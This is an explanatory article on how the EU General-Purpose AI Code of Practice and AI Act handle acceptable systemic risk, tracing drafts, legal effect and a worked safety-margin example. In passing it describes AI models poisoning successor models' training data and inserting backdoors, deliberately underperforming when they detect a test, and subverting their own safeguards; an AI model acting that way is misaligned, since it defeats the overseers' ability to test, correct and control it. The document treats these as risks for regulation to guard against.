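# Systemic risk acceptance criteria in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

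## What the AI Act requires and what "acceptable risk" means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in a process run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

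The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs it (a Signatory) promises to go ahead with such a model only if its systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities, are acceptable. The Code sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable. Each Signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, justifies them to the AI Office and applies them to its own models. This arrangement can be called delegated acceptance.

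For general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the requirement that risk be acceptable comes from the Code. The AI Act has a test of acceptable risk, but only for a different class of product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not add one for these models.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

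Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Omnibus did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. That comes to five expected deaths a year. A faulty machine that kills exactly five people every year would get the same score. Most people would worry much more about the attack, so multiplication leaves something out.

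Because the Act calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity, it leaves room for formulas other than multiplying the two. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that the Act implies an approach that puts severity first. They also point out that a probability means little without a specified event, such as an attack in a given year or an attack at any time while the model is in use. They found no official method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. For a new model, there is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability.

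Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If filters and account monitoring make the imagined attack ten times less likely, the residual risk is a one-in-100,000 chance a year, or half an expected death a year. Better testing could make that estimate more accurate, but no test could show whether the risk is tolerable. That depends on what the model is good for, who benefits, who bears the danger and what further safeguards would cost.

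*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes what happens when regulators try to avoid this second question. EU rules on medical devices told manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which the Commission interpreted as ruling out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they could not tell when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs against benefits, but in a separate document. Manufacturers still had to decide how much risk to accept, but the regulator could no longer see their reasoning. This is probably the best argument for making companies write down their acceptance criteria, whoever chooses the level.

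### Which models the strict rules cover

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A system is something people use for a purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. The company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, and the Act applies to providers wherever they are headquartered.

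All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under Article 53, mostly about documentation and copyright. The strictest duties apply to a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There are two ways in:

- The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.
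- The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

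The Omnibus did not amend Articles 51, 52 or 55. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which still contains both the 10^25 presumption and the power to designate.

The 10^25 threshold, the only hard number in this part of the Act, measures how much computation a developer used to train a model. Crossing it triggers duties, but it does not set a limit on risk. A provider may train a model with a hundred times as much computation and sell it in the EU, provided it meets those duties.

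The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) identifies the kinds of risk a provider must consider, but it also sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. This definition is broad enough to cover both an engineered epidemic and mass manipulation, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls it a flexible yet uncertain legal category.

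### "Assess and mitigate"

Article 55(1) sets out four duties. The provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

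Article 55(1) requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but does not say by how much. In ordinary language, a provider that cuts a catastrophic risk by a tenth has mitigated it. Legislators can hardly have meant that to be enough, and a court would probably read in some standard, perhaps from Article 1, which includes a "high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act's purpose. But it is hard to infer an acceptable level of systemic risk from Article 55(1) itself, because the article requires an adequate level of cybersecurity and specifies no level for systemic risk, arguably the more important matter.

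It is also unclear how early the duty begins. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before market release from the Act. Lawyers can therefore argue over whether the duty applies to a powerful model that its developer has finished but not yet released. Similar disputes arise throughout the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the chapter, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

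### The acceptability test for high-risk systems

The legislators included an acceptability test in Article 9, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or essential services. Under Article 9(5), the provider must take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 9(8) adds that the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 55 has no counterpart to either requirement.

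The argument about medical devices described above also shaped the wording of Article 9. The Commission's 2021 proposal took the phrase "as far as possible" from the device rules. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the European Parliament wanted risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced as far as technically feasible, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final text kept technical feasibility but omitted the word "reasonably" and the involvement of outside stakeholders.

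Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk either. It does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable, but in the first instance this has to be the provider, who runs the risk management system. Providers therefore set the level under both regimes. However, a high-risk system breaches the express terms of the Act if its residual risk could not reasonably be judged acceptable. For a general-purpose model, the Commission would have to argue that an unacceptable residual risk shows a failure to "mitigate".

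The history of the Act explains much of the mismatch. Article 9 was part of the original proposal, which followed the pattern of EU product safety law. Lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and left the detail to a code of practice.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter then supplied the missing test of acceptability. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Signatories undertake in Commitment 4 to define acceptance criteria and to proceed only where the systemic risks meet them. The Omnibus has since postponed Article 9, which contains the Act's own acceptability test, to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The test in the voluntary Code is therefore already in use before the statutory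 one applies.

### What signing the Code does in law

Under Article 55(2), a provider can use a code of practice, a European harmonised standard, or some other adequate means to show that it meets its duties.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that it complies with a duty as far as the standard covers that duty (the "presumption of conformity"). When the Code appeared, no such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested one. The Omnibus calls for a new standards request, which concerns high-risk systems.

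The Code does not give its Signatories the same presumption of conformity, although some papers say it does. Under Article 55(2), a provider "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but the next sentence attaches the presumption to standards alone. Recital 41 of the Omnibus confirmed in July 2026 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's own objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

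A presumption of conformity would give a Signatory a strong starting position even if it wrote very lenient acceptance criteria, followed every procedural step in the Code and concluded that its model was acceptable. Without that presumption, the Commission can still find that the Signatory has not adequately mitigated the risk under Article 55.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. Until 2026, Article 56(6) also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers in the law, and to give that code "general validity within the Union". The Omnibus deleted this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the utmost account of the opinion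 of the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and publishes the result.

Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure is gone, so "approved" presumably now means "assessed as adequate". Recital 41 supports that reading, but it cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives. The intended reference is almost certainly Article 55(2).

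The Commission still has one way to make detailed rules binding. It may issue common rules of its own if a code is missing or inadequate, according to a recital to the original Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. To replace the present Code this way, the Commission would first have to reverse its finding that the Code is adequate. For now, then, it has no simple way to make the Code's acceptability test, or a future version that includes a number, binding on every provider.

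### Providers that do not sign

A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A provider can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means how it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, explain how the Commission will treat providers that adhere to the Code and those that do not. For providers that adhere, it will focus enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, according to the summary in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It expects other providers to report the measures they have taken, and they may receive more requests for information. The Commission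 can also count commitments under a code in a provider's favour when it sets a fine.

Signatories to the Code have promised to apply an acceptability test, while other providers have at most a strong incentive to do so. Article 55 does not mention acceptance criteria, so a non-signatory could reasonably argue from the text that it only has to assess its risks and reduce them substantially, without defining "acceptable". That argument looks weaker in practice, because the Commission has to judge whether the provider's alternative is adequate, and the Code is the only detailed standard the Commission has endorsed. If a provider had not explained when it would hold a model back, the Commission would likely ask it to.

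### When the duties apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. During the year in between, it expected providers to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus kept that date, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Orrick notes that the Commission does not require providers to retrain these models where that is not feasible, but providers must disclose and justify any missing information about them.

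## How the drafts treated acceptable risk, November 2024 to March 2025

Article 55 sets no acceptable level of systemic risk, so the Code's drafters had to decide whether to set one. In all three drafts published before the final text, the provider chose the level, but the drafts differed in how far they constrained that choice. The second came closest to setting a common level for all providers, and the third moved away from it.

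### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. They led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and the others on systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of the last three groups wrote the safety and security part. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

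Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that more than 1,400 stakeholders gave input. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model providers also had more than ten workshops of their own with the chairs, according to *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) by Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

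### First draft: an "intolerable" tier

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared in November 2024, about a month after drafting began. It required each provider to draw up its own "tiers of severity" and sort a model's dangerous capabilities, its dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into them. In at least one tier, the risk had to be "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards".

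The words "absent appropriate safeguards" meant that a model that reached the intolerable tier needed safeguards and was barred from sale only if they fell short.

The chairs had not settled on the tiers, and asked readers what they should be and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They also asked whether "severity" was the right word, since the Act defines risk by probability as well as severity. A tier based only on severity is not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because a terrible outcome may be extremely unlikely.

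Elsewhere, the draft required providers to work out how a model could lead to each systemic risk and how probable each route was, but no provision specified a probability that would be too high. The closest was a line in the drafting principles about providers having to "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of severe harm, but the chairs did not define "extremely rare".

Providers had to match each tier with safeguards that would at least keep risk below the intolerable level. They also had to write down when they would stop developing or releasing a model, and what would allow them to continue, such as better safeguards or "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis".

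That second route gave companies a lot of room to proceed. Weighing benefits is reasonable in itself, but the company that stood to earn money from the model would do the weighing, after its own rules had required it to stop. The main check was that the company had to include the analysis in its report to the AI Office.

The first draft also required that report to be the one the company used internally to make its decision. This would have addressed the hidden cost-benefit reasoning that Fraser and Bello y Villarino described with medical devices. The chairs removed the requirement in the second draft. Respondents had called it onerous, and the chairs noted that it might lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

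### Second draft: a common scale, "where possible"

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, replaced "intolerable" with "unacceptable" and used tiers to grade risks instead of capabilities. For every systemic risk it identified, a provider had to name at least one tier that it would treat as unacceptable, even if only when safeguards were missing, and justify its choice.

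The provider still set the tiers, but the same measure added two constraints:

- Where possible, providers would define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories".
- Providers would follow guidance from the AI Office where it was available, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk".

Without a common scale, two companies could both truthfully report that their models are below the unacceptable tier, even if one company's standard were far stricter. The stricter company might treat a model as unacceptable if it can help a novice make a known pathogen, while the other might draw the line at helping an expert design a new one. A common scale would have made this difference obvious.

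The line about guidance was potentially more important. If the AI Office had published guidance defining an unacceptable level of risk, even a numerical one, Signatories would already have promised to follow it, with no need to amend the Code. This is the closest any draft came to letting a public authority set the level, though the AI Office would first have had to write the guidance.

The many numbers in the second draft measured compliance. One "key performance indicator" was the percentage of identified risks for which the provider had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A provider could meet that target even with very lenient tiers. Providers' estimates of the risks could be quantitative or qualitative.

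The consequences of failing the test became stricter. A provider had to compare its risk estimates with its tiers, taking account of residual risk. It was not to proceed if its safeguards could not keep risk below the unacceptable level, or if they did too little about a risk already below that level. To resume, it had to add safeguards and do any assessments needed to show that they worked. The draft dropped the cost-benefit route, although the chairs still encouraged providers to consider a model's benefits when justifying its release.

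The chairs also made clear that providers did not need outside permission. The first draft had told providers to describe when their decisions would "require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. The second only required them to disclose whether outsiders had any say in those decisions.

### Third draft: "acceptance criteria"

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, introduced the term "systemic risk acceptance criteria". Its Measure II.1.2 required each provider to describe and justify the criteria "by which they will decide whether the systemic risk" from its models is acceptable. Tiers became one part of those criteria.

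Tiers were now mandatory for only four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Large-scale illegal discrimination, which was on the second draft's mandatory list, had been removed. For each risk, a provider had to name at least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier". The tiers had to be measurable, with an explanation of how each one related to a harmful outcome. The provider also had to explain how it would recognise an unacceptable risk without relying on the tiers, which would help if a model was dangerous in a way the provider had not foreseen.

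The chairs gave two examples to show how a tier might look, without endorsing their content:

- **Cyber offence.** The unacceptable tier is a model that can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a cost no higher than that of human experts. Before a model reaches this tier, the provider needs security strong enough to resist state-level attackers. The chairs added that such security did not yet exist.
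- **Loss of control.** The unacceptable tier is a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting hidden backdoors. The provider must keep its models from ever reaching this tier.

Neither example includes a probability. The loss-of-control example also describes something that has already gone wrong. A company that called the risk unacceptable only after observing this behaviour would be too late, so it would also need earlier warning signs.

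The chairs explained that they removed the common scale from this draft because it "contradicted the flexibility afforded to Signatories" to define tiers in different ways. One provider could define its tiers by what a model can do and another by expected harm, and a single scale could not cover both because they have no common unit. The chairs kept the flexibility, but they could equally have kept tiers comparable by prescribing one kind for everyone.

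The draft also dropped the specific reference to AI Office guidance on the unacceptable level, a change that the note on changes does not mention. It now required criteria to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, "or AI Office guidance where available". The AI Office could still have issued guidance on the level under this wording, but providers would have had more room to argue that they could follow something else.

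At the same time, the third draft made risk assessment more quantitative. Providers had to state their risk estimates quantitatively "where possible and appropriate" and make best efforts to track quantitative indicators for the four mandatory risks. One example of such an estimate was that a model had an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses.

A numerical limit could take almost the same form. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had suggested a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. It described such risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. Markus Anderljung later helped draft the Code as a vice-chair of the group on governance. Under the third draft, providers would report this kind of figure and set the maximum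 themselves.

If a provider found a risk acceptable, it still had to consider whether to reduce it further. If it found the risk unacceptable, it had to take "appropriate steps". For an unreleased model, these included adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. For a released model, the provider could restrict, withdraw or recall it, or "otherwise address the systemic risks", which could cover almost any measure. The provider then had to assess the risk again before proceeding.

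### What changed after March 2025

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary of 14 March, describes providers separating risks into "acceptable and unacceptable tiers". This summarises the third draft slightly loosely, since only the unacceptable tier was mandatory. The final Code instead requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The chairs therefore made the change in the last round of drafting, between 11 March and the Code's publication on 10 July 2025.

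They do not seem to have explained this change. Their statement at the front of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* refers generally to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not mention it. The final text also lacks the notes on changes that accompanied the second and third drafts.

The wording may have changed because "unacceptable tier" was a confusing name for a level that a model could reach and still be acceptable, given good safeguards. If so, the new wording fixed the confusion. However, providers also no longer have to attach the word "unacceptable" to a specific, measurable level.

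The final text, from July, also ties tiers to model capabilities, whereas the third draft, from March, had let providers define them purely by expected harm or estimated risk. The decision rule became firmer too, with providers promising to decide whether to proceed "based on" the comparison with their criteria, where the March draft had them use it "to inform" the decision.

### What participants asked for

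Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, commented on two of the drafts. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, it mainly objected that a few large developers had chosen, framed and measured the risk categories without external scrutiny. It wanted someone outside the companies, such as the AI Act's scientific panel, to coordinate research on risks and safeguards. It did not ask for a numerical level of acceptable risk.

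In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face welcomed the measure on acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent. But it objected to three of the four mandatory risks, arguing that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure. On manipulation, it pointed out that developers would define both "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, and that their commercial interests might conflict with public health. This is a serious problem for delegated acceptance, because a company that decides what counts as harmful can weaken even a strict limit on harmful manipulation.

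Later in March, several of the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led them for the member states. The legislators objected that the third draft made it voluntary for providers to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but they made no request about how much risk is acceptable.

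The legislators cited EU case law under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject, and argued that a code of practice therefore could not narrow the list of risks. An opponent of a numerical limit could have made a similar argument, since the amount of catastrophic risk that Europeans must tolerate looks like an essential rule, and thirteen appointed experts would have been setting it.

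AI companies' positions on this point are less clear. The chairs attributed several changes to "stakeholder feedback", including the decision to make tiers optional for some risks, but did not identify the stakeholders. The industry letter that Papadatos mentions, from 46 chief executives, asked for a two-year pause in the obligations for general-purpose models, which would have delayed the acceptance test along with the other obligations.

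Among people working on AI safety, Papadatos came close to asking for a fixed level of acceptable risk, though only just after the final Code appeared. He argued that future rules should work towards explicit thresholds, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but he accepted that setting them for every AI risk would be hard for now. Campos noted that the final Code allows quantitative thresholds. Some of the 690 survey responses on the first two drafts may have gone further.

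### The chairs' reasons for leaving out a number

None of the three drafts directly explains why there is no numerical limit on acceptable risk, but the chairs' explanations of some related decisions suggest what reasons they might have given.

The third draft dropped all the key performance indicators, in several cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could hit the target while missing its purpose. A numerical risk limit would have had a similar weakness. The provider would estimate its own risk and could choose favourable assumptions, with no record of past catastrophes to check the estimate against. But a provider that writes its own risk tiers can also make them lenient from the start, so this weakness is a better argument for independent estimates than for letting the provider set the acceptable level of risk.

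The chairs also narrowed the forecasts that providers had to make, from risk tiers in general to dangerous capabilities. Stakeholders had told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. This feedback is probably the best clue to the chairs' thinking, because a limit on risk has to refer to outcomes.

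## The acceptance test in the final Code, July 2025

In the final Code, as in the drafts, the provider sets the acceptance criteria. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the acceptance test in Commitments 2 to 6 of its Safety and Security chapter. The official copy can be downloaded from the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

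The steps are:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model might pose (Measure 2.1).
2. Write scenarios for how each one could happen (Measure 2.2).
3. Test the model, trace how it could lead to harm, and estimate how probable and how severe that harm would be (Measures 3.2 to 3.4).
4. Apply the acceptance criteria, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1).
5. Proceed if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and return to step 1 (Measure 4.2).

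A provider must complete all of this before it places a model on the market. It must repeat the process when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds and, for its most capable models, usually at least every six months. In between, it runs lighter checks, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" it chooses, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computation or the model is opened to a wider group of users.

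### Writing the criteria in advance

The criteria go into the provider's Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes its whole risk process. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must contain:

- a description and justification of the acceptance criteria, including the risk tiers and how the provider uses them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards the provider would need once a model reaches each tier;
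- for each risk with tiers, an estimate of when the provider expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain the assumptions behind it. This requirement is useful because a company that expects to reach a tier in six months, and has no safeguards ready for it, will have documented the problem.

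The provider must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers this early commitment critical. Providers that fix their risk tolerance beforehand cannot adjust it when a release is at stake.

However, Measure 1.3 requires providers to update their Frameworks "as appropriate" and does not forbid them from raising a tier after seeing a model's test results. It is also unclear whether the two-week deadline applies to updates. A provider that raised a tier would have to record how and why it changed the Framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

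### Identifying the risks

Every provider must assess the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever its model is like:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
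- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It starts from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition. The appendix gives many examples of these, including major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The provider then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk and decides which meet the definition.

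This decision matters because a risk that the provider leaves off the list needs no acceptance criteria. Discrimination is likely to be left off. Gardhouse and colleagues note that models well behind the frontier also produce biased outputs, so it is uncertain whether this bias counts as "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. The four mandatory risks do not cover this omission either. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), they almost never refer to fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

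### From scenarios to estimates

For each risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one cyber scenario, a criminal gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and then attack hospitals in several countries. The provider chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the result is "appropriate".

Appendix 3 sets stricter rules for testing. The provider's testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people in the scenario. If the scenario involves professional hackers with custom tools, typing a few questions into a chat window is not enough. Testers must also guard against the model deliberately underperforming because it has detected a test. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most tests.

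Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for the exemption described below or the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluators. A provider that found none must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 3.3, the provider uses risk modelling to connect the test results to the scenarios. It works out how the model's output could lead to the harm: what the gang would ask for, what it would still have to do itself, and where defenders could stop it. Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

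These estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One example is a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". Another combines a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high". Only the last example uses figures, with a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. A provider can therefore complete the entire test without quantifying any risk.

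There is a case for describing likelihood in words, because a figure of 0.3% for an engineered pandemic would be mostly guesswork and might look more reliable than it is. However, "unlikely" might mean 1% to one company and 20% to another, and readers of their Frameworks would not know that the meanings differed.

### What Measure 4.1 requires

Measure 4.1 contains the test itself. For each systemic risk it has identified, the provider must define "appropriate" risk tiers that meet three conditions:

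- They are defined in terms of model capabilities. They may also take in the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A provider may use another kind of criterion if tiers do not suit a risk, but only for risks outside the four specified ones. For example, it could perhaps judge a privacy risk by a panel's verdict, but it must use tiers for cyber offence.

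The provider must then describe how it will use the tiers or other criteria to decide whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. It must justify how using them this way "ensures" that both are acceptable. Finally, it applies the criteria to the model, adding a safety margin and taking into account everything it learned in the earlier steps.

#### Why capabilities

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, described tiers that would sort AI systems by the harm they are expected to cause rather than by their capabilities, with a set of safeguards for each tier. The final Code rules out tiers based only on expected harm.

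Capabilities have the advantage that a provider can test for them before release. But how dangerous a capability is depends heavily on who has access to it. A model that writes working attack code poses less risk if only 200 vetted security firms can use it than if anyone can download it for free. A tier defined only by capabilities is the same in both cases, so the provider has to account for the difference when it explains how it uses its tiers.

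Measure 4.1 only requires providers to take their estimates of a risk's probability and severity into account. A provider may compare these estimates with the tiers, as CSET describes, but it can also compare test scores with a capability tier and treat the estimates as background.

#### The tier that the model has not reached

A model can reach a high tier and still pass the test. The Framework must describe the safeguards needed at each tier, so a provider can treat the model as acceptable once those safeguards are in place. The unreached tier ensures only that the scale extends beyond the present model.

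If a model exceeds the highest tier, the provider has to define a higher one but does not have to call it unacceptable. In principle, a provider could keep adding tiers as its models improve, attach safeguards to each, and never describe a level at which it would stop. The third draft's requirement to name an unacceptable tier would have made this harder. Under the final Code, the provider would still have to justify each step to the AI Office.

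Some accounts of the Code miss this change. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) states that the Code mandates "measurable risk tiers, unacceptable risk thresholds, and quantitative risk indicators". The final text includes measurable tiers but no unacceptable risk thresholds, and it does not require quantitative indicators because Measure 3.4 allows purely qualitative estimates.

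The likely cause is that Kyrychenko and colleagues mixed versions of the Code. They quote the final Measure 4.1 alongside a passage about a tier at which a risk "is considered to be unacceptable" and another that refers to "Commitment II.3". Neither passage appears in the final chapter, where the commitments are numbered from 1 to 10.

The old wording also remained in practical guides. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a template Framework for companies to adapt (METR, 2025). An earlier version used the term "unacceptable systemic risk tier", and a company that still works from it will produce a Framework stricter than the Code requires. The August 2025 version, written for the final Code, adds parts on similarly safe models and on timelines to higher tiers.

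#### The overall risk

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing each of four catastrophes (the figures are invented). If the four are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about four in 1,000. A provider that accepts one in 1,000 for each must also decide whether it accepts four in 1,000 for the model as a whole.

The Code does not define overall systemic risk or give a method for combining separate risks. Allowing qualitative estimates probably weakens the acceptance test most when providers judge overall risk, because they can make a rough calculation from numbers but cannot add up four ratings of "moderate". It is hard to see how anyone would show that the total is acceptable in that case except by asserting it.

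### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a margin because test results can make a model look safer than it is. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account three sources of error and change:

- **The sources of the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when someone connects it to better tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls under-elicitation. The provider should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
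- **The safeguards.** Users may get around them, somebody may switch them off, or the model itself may subvert them.

The Code does not set a size for the margin or a formula for calculating it.

### A worked example

The provider, the model and all the figures in this example are invented.

A provider tests a new model on a set of realistic hacking tasks. Its Framework contains a cyber tier that begins at a success rate of 50%. Below that rate, the provider regards the risk as acceptable with its ordinary safeguards. At 50% or above, it regards the risk as acceptable only if it restricts the most sensitive uses to vetted security professionals and its filters stop at least 95% of misuse attempts in adversarial tests.

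The model succeeds at 38% of the tasks. Outside experts using better tools later got scores up to 8 percentage points higher with the provider's earlier models, so the provider adds 8 points for under-elicitation. It adds another 6 points for improvements it expects after the assessment. The adjusted score is 38 + 8 + 6 = 52%, so the provider must treat the tier as reached.

The model has only ordinary safeguards at this stage, so its cyber risk is not acceptable under the provider's own criteria. Measure 4.2 then requires the provider to do the following before it proceeds:

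1. Keep the model off the market, or restrict its release, as necessary.
2. Add safeguards.
3. Identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new decision about whether they are acceptable.

In the second round the adjusted score is still 52%, because filters and access controls do not change what the underlying model can do. If the new filters stop 98% of misuse attempts, subtracting 2 points for tricks that the provider's testers have not discovered leaves 96%. This is above the 95% the provider requires for that tier, so it may release the model if it has also restricted sensitive uses.

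A total margin of less than 12 points would have reversed the first result. For example, if the provider had allowed 4 points for under-elicitation and 3 for later improvement, the adjusted score would have been 45%, and the provider could have released the model immediately with ordinary safeguards.

The method of combining the allowances can matter as much as their size. Statisticians often combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, since two large errors in the same direction are unlikely. Allowances of 8 and 6 points then combine to √(64 + 36) = 10 points, which gives an adjusted score of 48%.

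| Allowance for under-elicitation and later improvement | Adjusted score | Tier counts as reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 points, added | 52% | Yes |
| 8 and 6 points, combined as independent errors | 48% | No |
| 4 and 3 points, added | 45% | No |

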